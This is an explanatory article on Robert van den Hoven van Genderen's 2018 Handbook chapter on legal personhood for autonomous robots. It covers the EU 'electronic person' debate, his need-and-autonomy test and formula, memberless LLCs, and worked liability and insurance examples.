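# Robert van den Hoven van Genderen's chapter on legal personhood for artificially intelligent robots (2018)

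## What is the chapter about, and what does legal personhood mean?

"Legal personhood in the age of artificially intelligent robots" is a chapter by the Dutch lawyer Robert van den Hoven van Genderen about whether the law should treat some robots as persons, with their own rights and duties, or continue to treat all of them as things. It was published on 28 December 2018 in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Woodrow Barfield and Ugo Pagallo. In *Robot as a Legal Entity, Legal Dream or Nightmare?* (February 2017), he had already asked whether a future society can function without any form of legal personality for autonomous, artificially intelligent entities. He answered that certain robots, such as social or law-enforcement robots, might need some form of legal personality to carry out their tasks, provided that it is socially and legally necessary. The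 status might be *sui generis* (a legal category of its own), and he expected it to require some kind of certification.

No open copy of the Handbook chapter was found, so this account of van den Hoven van Genderen's views rests mainly on the 2017 article, which is free to read in full in the online law journal Jusletter IT, and on a short post he wrote a month later. The chapter's title, place in the book and length come from the book's contents list. The text names any of his other chapters that it uses as a source.

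He had experience in legal practice as well as at the university. According to *Rob van den Hoven van Genderen*, his author page on the robotics news site Robohub, he was director of the Center for Law and Internet at the law faculty of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and managing partner of the Amsterdam firm Switchlegal Lawyers. Before that, he had directed regulatory affairs for the telecoms companies BT Netherlands and Telfort and advised the Council of Europe and NATO on privacy. Weblaw's *Robert van den Hoven van Genderen* also lists fellowships at Peking University and at Tohoku University in Japan. He still gave the Amsterdam center as his affiliation in *Do We Need New Legal Personhood in the Age of Robots and AI?* (2018), his Springer chapter on the same question.

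Van den Hoven van Genderen's chapter is number 8 of 25 in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. It begins on page 213 and is about 38 pages long. It appears in Part II, "Regulation of artificial intelligence", with chapters by Shawn Bayern on private law, John Frank Weaver on regulation in the United States and Antje von Ungern-Sternberg on autonomous driving. A second edition (Barfield and Pagallo, 2025) came out in June 2025 with 31 chapters. Judging by its contents list, it has no chapter devoted to legal personhood, and van den Hoven van Genderen did not contribute. Bayern, Weaver and von Ungern-Sternberg each wrote a chapter for it on a different subject from their earlier one.

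### Persons and things in law

Legal personhood is the status of being a person rather than a thing in law. Van den Hoven van Genderen often calls it "legal personality", and a note to his later chapter *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* equates the two terms. According to Kurki's *Legal Personhood*, legal persons are usually understood as the beings that hold rights or duties, or at least can hold them. This ability is called legal capacity. Anyone who has it is a legal subject, and the things over which subjects hold rights are legal objects.

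Suppose a woman buys a car from a dealership. She has legal capacity, so she can own the car and owe money for it. She also has capacity to act, which means she can take on such rights and debts by herself. Signing the contract is a legal act because she does it in order to change a legal position. If she then reverses into a lamp post, she will owe compensation, but the collision is not a legal act because she did not intend it to change anyone's legal position.

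A person can have the capacity to hold rights without the capacity to exercise them. Van den Hoven van Genderen quotes the German rule that a human being's legal capacity begins with the completion of birth, so even an infant can inherit a house. But a parent or guardian must sell it on the child's behalf, and the money then belongs to the child. A court may also place an adult who has lost their reason under guardianship. That adult still owns property, but someone else must sign for them.

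The dealership is a company, and therefore an artificial legal person. It owns the cars on its forecourt, it can sue a customer who does not pay, and the customer can sue it over a faulty gearbox. Humans have to act on its behalf. Van den Hoven van Genderen points out that a company can also be the object of a legal act. Its owners may sell it, split it up or wind it up, which nobody may do to the woman or her son. He adds that artificial persons have different powers and responsibilities depending on their purpose and function.

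A car is only a legal object. People own it, insure it and answer for what it does, while the car itself can't own or owe anything. Van den Hoven van Genderen wrote in *Artificial people* (2017), the Robohub post that followed his article, that a robot is in the same position under current civil law. His difficulty with this concerns legal acts. In the article he imagines search programs that meet online, exchange codes and reserve a seat without human confirmation. If only legal subjects can perform legal acts, then either the reservation is the act of some person behind the program, or the program is more than an object. He thought that a robot that acts with the intention of changing a legal position must have some status beyond that of an object. This argument depends heavily on the word "intention", but he does not explain in the article what it would take for a program to have one.

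The law can separate the two capacities in other ways than it does for a child. Dutch married women could hold rights, but until a reform that parliament passed in 1956 they needed their husbands' permission to perform legal acts. Van den Hoven van Genderen lists the married woman of that time as a possible comparison for a robot, along with the instrument, the animal, the slave and the child, and says that the robot's role in society must determine which one fits. He gives a harsher case in a note to *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?*, where American law denied slaves many of the rights of persons but still held them responsible for their crimes, and so treated them as persons almost only for punishment.

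Cases like these fit the account in Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), a philosophy blog, which treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. Owning property is one of the rights, and compensating people for harm is one of the duties. A legislature can grant some parts of the bundle without the rest. *AI as Legal Persons*, by Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, divides the prevailing theories into "clustered" ones, such as the bundle account, and "singularist" ones, which treat personhood as a single thing that an entity has or lacks. The distinction matters for robots because a singularist has to decide whether a care robot is a person, while someone who holds the clustered view can ask whether it should be able to order medicine in its own name and leave open whether it should own anything or have any claim to protection. Van den Hoven van Genderen takes the clustered view,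 since he writes throughout of a "degree" of legal personality.

On either theory, nothing prevents a legislature from making a robot a person. Legislatures have done it for entities with no body or mind. Van den Hoven van Genderen mentions the foundations that maintained temples in ancient Egypt, and the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which he calls the first multinational corporation. The Philosophical Disquisitions post concludes that the real question is whether we should make robots persons. People still disagree about what would count as a reason. The chapter *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) offers three possible grounds for personhood: moral worth, sentience, or the capacity to take a useful part in the legal order. Van den Hoven van Genderen discusses free will, intelligence and the soul in the 2017 article, but his conclusion depends on the third ground. A robot would get its status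 because society needed it to have one, much as merchants needed companies, whether or not it felt anything.

### The "electronic person" and the open letter

His article appeared during a political debate about the legal status of robots. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, had presented a draft report on robotics to its legal affairs committee. In a passage that van den Hoven van Genderen quotes, she asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether the law should create a new category for them. The resulting resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dropped the list of existing categories and kept the question about a new one. Parliament adopted it on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions.

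The members who voted for it were mainly worried about damage. They reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less anyone can regard it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user. If a robot makes its own decisions and hurts somebody, the traditional rules may not establish who has to pay. The members also saw a similar gap in contract law, where machines had begun to choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude agreements.

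Paragraph 59 of the resolution contains six possible remedies. Five concern money and records: compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for manufacturers or owners who pay into such a fund, a choice between one general fund and separate funds for each category of robot, and a public register linking every robot to its fund. The sixth and most famous, paragraph 59(f), describes a specific legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also cover robots that make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently.

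Parliament only asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to "explore, analyse and consider" the six options when it assessed the impact of a future law. In paragraph 56 the members stated that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. The request was not binding, and the Commission could refuse it as long as it gave reasons, as the law firm CMS explains in *Do robots have rights?*. The paragraph on electronic persons lists one duty, to pay for damage, and no rights, although a robot could hardly pay anyone unless it could own money.

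Van den Hoven van Genderen published his article one week after the vote, but he had written it using the committee's reports. He disagreed with one detail of the committee's description of a smart robot, "absence of life in the biological sense", because he did not want to rule out living robots in advance. By the end of March he was asking for more than Parliament, which had conceived of the electronic person chiefly as a party that could be held liable for damage. In Robohub's *Artificial people*, he proposed that people should accept an intelligent robot that acts on its own as an "equal partner" in legal acts, including business dealings, once it had passed certification. He also called for an international committee of lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and others to work on the question.

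Organized opposition came a year later. Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the Commission because she feared that its forthcoming strategy on AI and robotics might include legal personality for autonomous robots. In her call for signatures, Nevejans (2018), in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots", and she reproduced paragraph 59(f) without the opening words that made it one of several options to study. That overstates what Parliament had done. The letter bears the date 5 April 2018, and 156 experts had signed it by the time of TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). (Nevejans later wrote the chapter on the EU's AI Act for the second edition of the Handbook.)

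The signatories, who came from robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics, called the creation of an electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). They thought that science fiction and a few sensational press announcements had distorted the Parliament's picture of robots. In October 2017, for example, the press had reported that Saudi Arabia was giving a robot citizenship. Science fiction is also common in the legal writing of the time. The discussion of the resolution on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog (2018) starts from two films, one of them *Bicentennial Man*, in which a robot played by Robin Williams lives among human beings. Van den Hoven van Genderen uses the same film in both of his 2017 texts, for the scenes in which the robot asks a court to recognize him as a natural person. He also uses more ordinary examples, such as software that screens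 job candidates and a care robot that orders household supplies.

The signatories' legal argument, whose central passages Gizmodo printed, considered whether a robot's status could be modelled on existing kinds of legal person. They argued that a status modelled on the natural person would give the robot human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and that this would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European human rights convention. A status modelled on the company would require human beings to represent and direct the robot, and the signatories held that a robot has none. The human rights argument is weak against paragraph 59(f), which proposed a specific status and mentioned no human rights; it works only if legal personhood must bring all these rights with it. The argument about companies is harder to answer, because every artificial person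 van den Hoven van Genderen uses as a precedent has people who act for it. He had touched on a possible reply in 2017, when he suggested that a guardian or receiver could take control of a robot as a "safety valve", though a robot that needs a guardian is not close to being an equal partner. He knew of the letter, since a note to *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* quotes its passage on human rights.

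People who had not signed also had doubts. Kate Darling, a specialist in robot ethics, told Gizmodo that electronic personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. Pagallo (2018), one of the Handbook's two editors, published *Vital, Sophia, and Co* in September 2018, three months before the Handbook came out. He argued that scholars and policy makers kept confusing legal personhood with legal agenthood. A legal agent can do things that have legal effects, such as concluding a contract for someone else, without having rights or duties of its own. Pagallo wanted lawmakers to think seriously about new forms of accountability and liability for what robots do as agents. He thought the idea of full legal personhood for robots should be discarded for the foreseeable future.

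## When should a robot have legal capacity?

In the 2017 article, van den Hoven van Genderen argues that a robot should have legal capacity when it acts autonomously and society needs it to perform legal acts. He starts from the law's existing recognition of non-human persons, which have different powers for different purposes. He concludes that lawmakers should settle a robot's status in the same way. He would have them consider its function, how far it works without human control, and whether society could manage if it remained a thing, and he gives little weight to what it is made of.

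Most robots fail this test. A welding arm in a car factory follows instructions, so it is a product, and whoever controls it is responsible for it. Van den Hoven van Genderen contrasts such machines with robots in surveillance, healthcare and social support, which he expected to work at their own discretion. His main example is a care robot that a social service sends to someone in need. It runs the household, orders goods and services, analyzes medical problems and eventually performs medical procedures. He compares it to an employee with a mandate to represent an institution. In the Robohub post he wrote that a care robot has to make arrangements with doctors and suppliers, which it can't do unless the law accepts some degree of legal personality.

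This last step is the weakest. The employee is a person, but the order binds the institution, and a program can do the same job without being a person. Simon Chesterman points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and similar laws already validate contracts made by electronic agents, and that the law treats a program's error as its user's own. Van den Hoven van Genderen concedes much of this. He writes that the robot's position does not have to change if people can trace responsibility to an identifiable person. So wanting care robots to order groceries doesn't create a "need" for legal personality unless the orders would lack a secure legal basis without it. He predicts that this will happen as autonomous systems deal more with one another, but he gives no example in which it already has.

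Autonomy is also hard to define. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, a critique of the European Parliament's electronic person, distinguishes three meanings of the word: self-consciousness, the ability to operate without supervision, and the ability to learn. A robot vacuum cleaner can operate without supervision, but Avila Negri thought no robot was self-conscious. Van den Hoven van Genderen describes a system in which human control is "barely noticeable or even absent", which is closest to operating without supervision. But on that reading many quite simple machines are autonomous, so which of them should have legal capacity depends almost entirely on social need.

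### Humans, companies, animals, slaves and wards

He compares robots with several existing kinds of person and thing, and the comparisons support different parts of his argument.

Humans hold rights without passing any test, and Van den Hoven van Genderen says that an artificial entity will not have the same rights. He considers the argument that a robot could qualify as a natural person because it thinks for itself and has free will, but calls this argument "certainly not watertight". He also points out that legal status varies with function even among humans, since police officers, doctors and journalists have special powers or protections because of their work.

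Companies and foundations are Van den Hoven van Genderen's main precedent for giving robots legal personality, since lawmakers created them to meet social and economic needs. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly argues that corporations, foundations and states have legal personhood because it serves practical purposes, such as bundling liability, and not because they are conscious. Van den Hoven van Genderen also thinks that people could monitor a robot with legal personality much as directors and shareholders monitor a company.

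The law can protect something without making it a person, as it does with animals. Dutch law no longer classes animals as things, and it punishes people who abuse or neglect them, but they still have no legal personality. Van den Hoven van Genderen asks whether the same rules should apply to robot pets, companion robots and sex robots. This comparison concerns protection, so it doesn't help a robot that needs to sign contracts. Attempts to win legal personhood for animals have mostly failed. In a note to *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* he cites a December 2014 New York decision about a chimpanzee. The court reasoned that rights presuppose duties. *From Slaves to Synths?* recounts the critics' reply that infants have no duties but are still persons. His own test avoids this dispute because it does not depend on what a robot deserves.

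The Roman slave is closer to what van den Hoven van Genderen wants. Writers had compared software agents to slaves since at least 2001, usually because both carry out tasks for a master. He objects that a slave was more than an instrument, since slaves could represent their masters, conclude transactions independently, appear as witnesses and be freed by their masters. Chesterman adds the *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed for a master, which Pagallo has called a "proto-limited liability company". The comparison is meant to show that the law can give something wide powers to act while still treating it as property. This helps van den Hoven van Genderen if he wants a special kind of legal object, a possibility he raises in a section heading. But it counts against his claim that whoever acts in order to change a legal position must be more than an object, because Roman slaves made contracts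 for centuries while legally remaining property. Chesterman also thinks that long-discarded slave law is a poor foundation for a modern proposal.

Van den Hoven van Genderen saw guardianship as a safeguard for robots, because people under guardianship show that a legal status can be reduced as well as expanded. Lawmakers could therefore grant a robot some independence without making it permanent.

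The precedents support the part of his test about need much better than the part about autonomy. Temples, foundations and trading companies became legal persons although none of them could act on its own. The Whanganui River in New Zealand, one of Chesterman's examples, is a legal person with human guardians. Autonomy is therefore not a requirement for personhood. It must matter to his argument because it explains why a human could not simply act for the robot, as the guardians do for the river.

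### The Turing test, certification and a status of its own

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator converses with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. Van den Hoven van Genderen thought that virtually every robot would be able to pass it, now or in the near future, but wrote that passing "would not create any legal responsibilities per se". He does not explain why, but two of his other claims supply a reason. First, he is concerned with the intelligence needed to take part in society, which includes understanding the consequences of one's legal acts, and a machine can imitate conversation without it. Second, he holds that legal status depends on need, so a robot that converses well has no claim to that status if nobody needs it to perform legal acts. Chesterman agrees that passing the test does not create legal responsibility, because the test measures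 deception in conversation, whereas legal responsibility rests on agency and intent.

Some other check is therefore necessary, and he proposes certification. A certificate would establish whether a robot may perform legal acts, and the robot's function would determine which ones. A care robot might have permission to order medicine, for example, but not to sell its patient's house. This is closer to a driving licence than to company registration, which involves no test of understanding. In the Robohub post, he says a robot would have to show intelligence above the level of the Turing test, the ability to respond to changing circumstances in a socially acceptable way, and an understanding of moral and legal norms. The Turing test is therefore still a minimum, which seems too strict for some of the machines he has in mind. A purchasing system that negotiates well with suppliers but can't hold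 a general conversation would fail, even if a hospital relied on it. He also doesn't explain how an examiner could tell whether a robot understands a norm or has only learned to comply with it.

Van den Hoven van Genderen leaves open whether lawmakers should amend the existing categories or create a *sui generis* status for certain autonomous robots. A new category is attractive because a robot is only partly like a company. People could sell or shut down either one, but a robot would make its own decisions, which a company can't do without people. He also thinks that no uniform set of rules could cover everything from vacuum cleaners to sex robots, so the new status would need several versions, adjusted to the reliability and purpose of each kind of robot. He expects the process to be slow, and recalls how long lawyers argued about accepting electronic documents and signatures.

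### The formula

The article condenses the test into a formula:

R = ai.mn > hi = rp

Van den Hoven van Genderen explains in his footnote that there is a need for legal personality if a robot's autonomous artificial intelligence, multiplied by social demand, exceeds human intelligence. The abbreviations *mn* and *rp* are probably Dutch, for *maatschappelijke noodzaak* (social necessity) and *rechtspersoonlijkheid* (legal personality). The equals signs in his formula can't have their usual meaning, because they would make legal personality equal to human intelligence. The footnote supports a simpler version: if ai × mn > hi, there is a need for rp.

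Multiplying the two quantities is sensible because a very high score on one can't make up for a zero on the other, as it could if he had added them. A robot that nobody needs scores zero however clever it is, and so does a machine that society badly needs but that has no intelligence of its own.

But he gives no units, and the results depend on them. The numbers in this table are invented, with human intelligence set at 100.

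| Machine | Intelligence (ai) | Demand (mn) | ai × mn | Above 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot, demand scored from 0 to 10 | 60 | 5 | 300 | Yes |
| The same care robot, demand scored from 0 to 1 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | No |
| Ticket-booking program, demand scored from 0 to 10 | 15 | 8 | 120 | Yes |
| Very intelligent machine with few uses, demand scored from 0 to 10 | 900 | 0.1 | 90 | No |

The care robot can gain or lose its claim to legal personality when someone changes the demand scale, even though nothing about the robot or society has changed. If demand runs from 0 to 1, no machine less intelligent than a human can qualify. If it runs from 0 to 10, the ticket-booking program qualifies with 15 points of intelligence because many people want tickets. That result conflicts with van den Hoven van Genderen's requirement that a robot should understand moral and legal norms. The last row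 is less of a problem for him, since he does not think intelligence alone earns a status.

The formula would also exclude his own precedents, such as the Dutch East India Company, which would score zero because a company has no artificial intelligence. It gives a yes or a no, whereas he argues everywhere else for degrees of legal personality. He offers the formula as a simplification, and it is best read as shorthand for the claim that autonomy and need both matter. Two separate minimum requirements would express this without letting high demand make up for low intelligence.

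### What the company analogy leaves out

Avila Negri criticizes the assumption that company law is a sound model to copy. Avila Negri is addressing the Parliament's resolution and Jacob Turner's book *Robot Rules* rather than van den Hoven van Genderen, but the criticism applies to anyone who uses companies as the main precedent.

Avila Negri argues that the term "legal person" works as a mental shortcut. When a company buys a building, lawyers can say that the company owns it instead of describing the relations among all the shareholders, directors and creditors. The shortcut is harmless as long as people remember what it stands for, but courts and lawyers came to treat the company as a single being with interests to protect, and overlooked the different relationships the term covers. Calling a robot a legal person could similarly hide the role of the programmers and businesses that built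 and deployed it.

The shortcut also suggests that only a person can have separate assets. Avila Negri replies that the law can set money aside for a purpose, for example in a compensation fund, without creating a legal person to own it. Limited liability can also harm people who, unlike a bank, can't negotiate better terms with a risky company, such as those living below a mine's waste dam. And legal persons tend to gain further rights. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed Hobby Lobby, a for-profit company, to rely on religious freedom when it refused to pay for some of its employees' contraceptives. Avila Negri treats such rights as a warning, while Van den Hoven van Genderen mentions American companies' constitutional rights to show how far legal personality can extend.

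Later work has found further differences between robots and companies. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca notes that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split one business among a great many of them, each with hardly any money. Many would also run on the same underlying model and could fail together. It may also be unclear what should count as one robot. Van den Hoven van Genderen asked whether a robot is a system, a unique entity or a species, but did not answer. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal person called an "A-corp", which the law would treat as a single actor even though the AI agents inside it keep changing.

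This criticism shows that the legal personhood of companies is not reason enough to make robots persons, though it does not refute the need-and-autonomy test. Anyone who proposes a new status has to name something it would do that a fund, an insurance policy or a rule of contract could not. Avila Negri also objects to a single model for surgical robots, military drones and social robots, but this objection applies less to Van den Hoven van Genderen, who had himself rejected uniform rules.

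### Bayern's company without people

Shawn Bayern, who also contributed to the Handbook, thinks American law already lets a program do most of what a person can do in private law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of business whose owners, called members, set its rules in an operating agreement. His central idea in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) is that an agreement can give legal effect to whatever state an algorithm is in. A contract can make a company's decisions depend on a program's output, just as it can make a payment depend on the temperature.

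Bayern (2019) sets out the procedure in four steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever the program determines. The founder then transfers the program's hardware and any intellectual property to the LLC, and finally leaves it. The LLC then has no members, but it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, as the program directs. Bayern calls this a "very close surrogate for legal personhood". In Oxford Law Blogs (2016), his co-authors describe such company structures as legal "housing" for autonomous systems.

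The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not allow an LLC to continue after its only member has left. Bayern replies with a variant in which the founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both, so that neither is ever without a member. He also argues that a single willing state would be enough, because other states accept the law of the state where a company was formed. Lynn LoPucki objects to the result, which he regards as a danger to the human race. Only Scherer's objection bears on whether the method works, and both it and Bayern's answer depend on predictions about what judges would do.

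If Bayern is right, the case for a new status is much weaker, at least in the United States. Van den Hoven van Genderen's imagined search program could reserve its seat through an LLC and pay from the LLC's account, so society would not need a new kind of person for that. The open letter's argument that a company must have humans to represent and direct it would also be in doubt. But the robot would still be a thing, because the third step makes it the property of the LLC it runs.

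The method also has none of the safeguards that van den Hoven van Genderen wanted. Bayern stresses that the program does not need to be intelligent. A simple escrow agent would do, as long as someone has arranged for a lawyer to respond if the company is sued. Nobody has to certify the program or show that society needs it. This suggests a better argument for a *sui generis* status than the one in the 2017 article. Programs may be able to obtain most of the powers of a person anyway, and a special status would let lawmakers attach conditions to those powers.

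Some legislatures have moved in this direction without making any AI system a person. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Wyoming has allowed decentralized autonomous organizations, which run largely on shared software, to form as LLCs since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed an act recognizing them in 2022. Delaware is considering an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which Stan's *Delaware AIC* (2026) describes as a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a supervised trial scheme. The supervision makes it closer to van den Hoven van Genderen's proposal than to Bayern's. Delaware had not adopted the plan as of 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman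 of the House Oversight Committee, asked the state's governor for documents about it in late October.

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count at least four American states that prohibit AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre oppose companies run only by machines and want natural persons to keep control of AI systems. They think the Delaware plan would, in practice, give an AI agent a corporation's rights. A ban that mentions only personhood might not stop this, since the program never becomes a person in Bayern's scheme.

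## Who holds the rights and duties when an autonomous agent acts?

Someone has to bear the consequences of what a robot orders or breaks, whether or not the robot is a legal person. In the 2017 article, van den Hoven van Genderen adopts a rule from M. Voulon, who wrote a 2010 dissertation on automated contracts. The rule attributes any legal effect a system causes to the natural or legal person who decided to put it into service. Van den Hoven van Genderen adds that the system itself can never bear legal responsibility "until there is a degree of legal personality", so the rule lets the law cope now without ruling out a different answer later.

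### Contracts between programs

A contract normally needs two parties who intend to be bound, which is a problem if two programs make the deal. Suppose the search program from the 2017 article reserves a seat through a theatre's booking program, and neither the customer nor the theatre's staff know about the sale when it happens. Under Voulon's rule, the sale still binds the customer and the theatre because each chose to use a program. The customer has a right to the seat and owes the theatre the price, while the programs have no rights or duties.

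For van den Hoven van Genderen, this works only while people can trace each system to a user or owner. His example of a complicated case is a self-driving car that relies on road managers, other motorists, the weather service, the manufacturer and the designer of its algorithm. A public register could identify the unknown operator of a program, but with the car, everyone involved may already be known, and the difficulty is how to divide the damages. Making the car a legal person would not help with that, because a court would still have to decide how much the car and the others should each pay.

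He also considers robots that represent people or institutions, and asks how a robot agent essentially differs from a human one. He expects responsibility to fall on the same officials, companies and governments as it does now. He is stricter about robots in public office. The law must establish a "robocop's" powers before the robot arrests a suspect. He is right to treat this separately, since an arrest without legal authority is unlawful no matter who pays compensation for it.

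A note to the chapter mentions a possible model for liability from a European draft of common private law rules. Under this model, an employer is liable for damage done by employees and others "similarly engaged", provided that the employer has at least some abstract possibility of directing and supervising them. A robot could count as one of these others. But the robots that most interest Van den Hoven van Genderen fit this condition poorly, because he describes them as working with little or no human control, which would weaken a claim against their user.

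His treatment of malfunctions has a similar weakness. He writes that a transaction may be annulled if a human representative loses their reason, and he thinks a robot's breakdown could likewise reduce its user's liability or even excuse everyone involved. That would be hard on the other party, because a supplier who receives an electronic order usually can't tell a malfunctioning program from one that has made a poor choice, and the user is in a much better position to test the program beforehand. The American approach of treating the program's error as the user's own avoids this problem.

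### What "equal partner" could mean

It is not obvious how a robot could be the "equal partner" he called for a month later in the Robohub post if all the effects of its acts belong to somebody else.

The phrase may only mean that a robot's act should be as valid as a human's. A purchasing clerk is an equal partner in this sense. The supplier can't ignore the clerk's order just because the clerk is not the company, and the company pays. This reading is consistent with Voulon's rule and with the other principles in the post, which he takes from Murphy and Woods. The first forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the whole system of human and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards, so the main duty falls on whoever deploys it.

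But he also complains in the Robohub post about the robot's status as an object. If he wants it to be a legal subject, it would be a party to the contract and owe its own debts, and Voulon's rule could not apply in full. The word "until" in the 2017 article suggests that he might reconcile the two texts by having the user answer for everything at first and the robot take over some responsibility once it has a certificate and some legal personality. He does not say how much it should take over, or whether the user should remain liable if the robot can't pay.

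So the texts are consistent on the modest reading, but that reading gives the robot nothing that requires personhood. On the stronger reading, personhood mainly changes who loses money when something goes wrong.

### A stairlift for a ground-floor flat

Suppose a care service places a robot with an elderly man who lives in a ground-floor flat. The robot confuses his file with another patient's and orders a made-to-measure stairlift for €4,000. The supplier builds it in good faith. Nobody can use it, so someone will lose the €4,000.

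If the robot is a tool, the care service has ordered a stairlift, just as if an employee had typed the wrong patient number into a form, and it owes the supplier €4,000. The service may be able to recover the money from the robot's manufacturer if a fault in the product caused the confusion, but the supplier doesn't have to wait for that separate dispute to be settled.

If the robot is an agent without being a person, the result is the same as long as the order was within its authority. But suppose the service had authorized the robot to spend no more than €500 on any item, and had told its suppliers so. The service could then refuse to pay. Under Dutch law, a human agent who exceeds their authority generally has to compensate the other party, but this robot has no money and can't owe any. The supplier therefore loses €4,000, unless lawmakers apply Voulon's rule strictly and make the service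 answer for all of the robot's orders. The supplier's own ordering system may also be a program that accepted the order in a fraction of a second, which weakens the argument that the supplier should have noticed the limit.

If the robot is a legal person and buys the stairlift in its own name, the robot owes the debt. With only €1,000 in its account, it pays €1,000 and the supplier loses €3,000. The care service pays nothing beyond what it put into the account. The robot also owns the stairlift, so the robot would have to complain if the rail arrived bent. Even if the order was correct, a second transaction would be needed to transfer the stairlift to the patient.

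| Status of the robot | Care service pays | Robot pays | Supplier loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | €4,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Agent, within its authority | €4,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Agent, outside its authority, service not bound | €0 | €0 | €4,000 |
| Person with €1,000 | €0 | €1,000 | €3,000 |

Van den Hoven van Genderen also suggests that a person's liability could depend on how much control they had over the system, which would change these figures. If a court decided that the care service had a quarter of the control, and applied this to the whole loss, the service would owe €1,000. Nobody would owe the other €3,000 if the robot were legally a thing. If it were a legal person with €1,000, the supplier would still lose €2,000. The proposal also rewards the service for supervising its robot less, when a patient would want it to supervise more.

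The World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a ‘person’?* (2017) describes a recommendation to use the same sliding scale, reducing the liability of a robot's creators as its autonomy rises, and to cover the shortfall with compulsory no-fault insurance.

### What insurance would change

A note to *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* quotes a European Parliament committee's proposal that producers should have to insure the robots they make, with a fund to compensate people where no insurance existed. If such a policy covered mistaken orders, the stairlift supplier would receive its €4,000 in every row of the table. Mistaken orders would have to be included expressly, since a policy modelled on compulsory car insurance would cover injuries and damaged property but not a bad purchase.

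Insurance makes the robot's status much less important to the supplier. It is also cheaper than giving every robot its own money. Suppose 10,000 care robots make 50 mistakes like this one in a year, causing €200,000 in losses. An annual premium of €20 per robot would cover them, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. If each robot were a legal person and had to pay the first €1,000 itself, the insurer would save €50,000 a year and the premium could fall to €15. But the owners would have to keep €10 million in the robots' accounts.

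A fund is most useful when there is no insurer to pay, for instance because the producer never bought a policy or nobody can identify the robot. If the fund were the only protection and every owner paid the same €20, a careless care service would pay no more than a careful one. An insurer, however, can raise the premium of a service whose robots keep ordering stairlifts. Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* criticizes the committee's plan for handing much of the responsibility to the insurance industry, but accepts that the plan might work. Lawmakers could partly answer this objection by requiring the service to pay the first few hundred euros of each loss.

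None of these arrangements requires the robot to be a legal person. Parliament's options included limited liability for owners who contribute to a fund, so lawmakers could cap the care service's loss at €1,000 directly.

### Persons who can't pay

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against electronic persons in 2017. They fear that people harmed by a robot would win in court but find too little money to collect, as happens to the stairlift supplier in the last row of the table. Businesses would then have an incentive to move their riskiest work to robots with little money.

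Bryson and her co-authors take as their main precedent the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the price of tin. The Council borrowed heavily, and when the price collapsed it could not repay its creditors. The English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council, which was a legal person, and not to the states that had set it up. With an ordinary company, a court can sometimes "pierce the veil" and make the people behind it pay. Bryson and her co-authors doubt this would work well for an autonomous robot, which might have nobody directing it.

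Pagallo replies that people can already escape responsibility when many humans and computers contribute to a result and nobody can tell who was at fault. That is true, but it does not show that an underfunded robot would improve matters. He also argues that keeping robots accountable is an empirical problem, for which scholars have proposed registers, insurance and funds set aside for each robot. Governments can experiment too, as Japan has done in special zones for testing robots, including one set up in Tsukuba in 2011.

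This second reply is better, and van den Hoven van Genderen could strengthen it with Voulon's rule. Even if nobody directs a robot today, somebody decided to put it into service, and the law could make that person guarantee the robot's debts. The care service would then owe the missing €3,000, and no business could gain by acting through a robot with an empty account. The supplier would be as well protected as if the robot were a tool, so it would gain nothing from the robot's personhood.

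Companies, too, can run out of money, and the law accepts this because limited liability encourages people to invest together. Novelli and colleagues doubt that this justification applies to AI systems, where there is often no group of people with a common business to run. *Property/Personhood and AI* (2024) agrees that separate assets do not serve the same purpose for AI as for companies. It warns of moral hazard, in which people take more risks when others bear the cost, and argues that any AI personhood would need governance structures equivalent to those of companies.

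### Agents that are not persons

Pagallo accuses Bryson and her co-authors, as well as the supporters of electronic persons, of confusing legal agenthood with personhood. He notes that the European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personality. He treats whether robots should conclude contracts as a question about efficient trade. Full personhood for human beings, in his view, rests on qualities such as dignity, consciousness and the capacity to suffer, and he saw no robot that had them.

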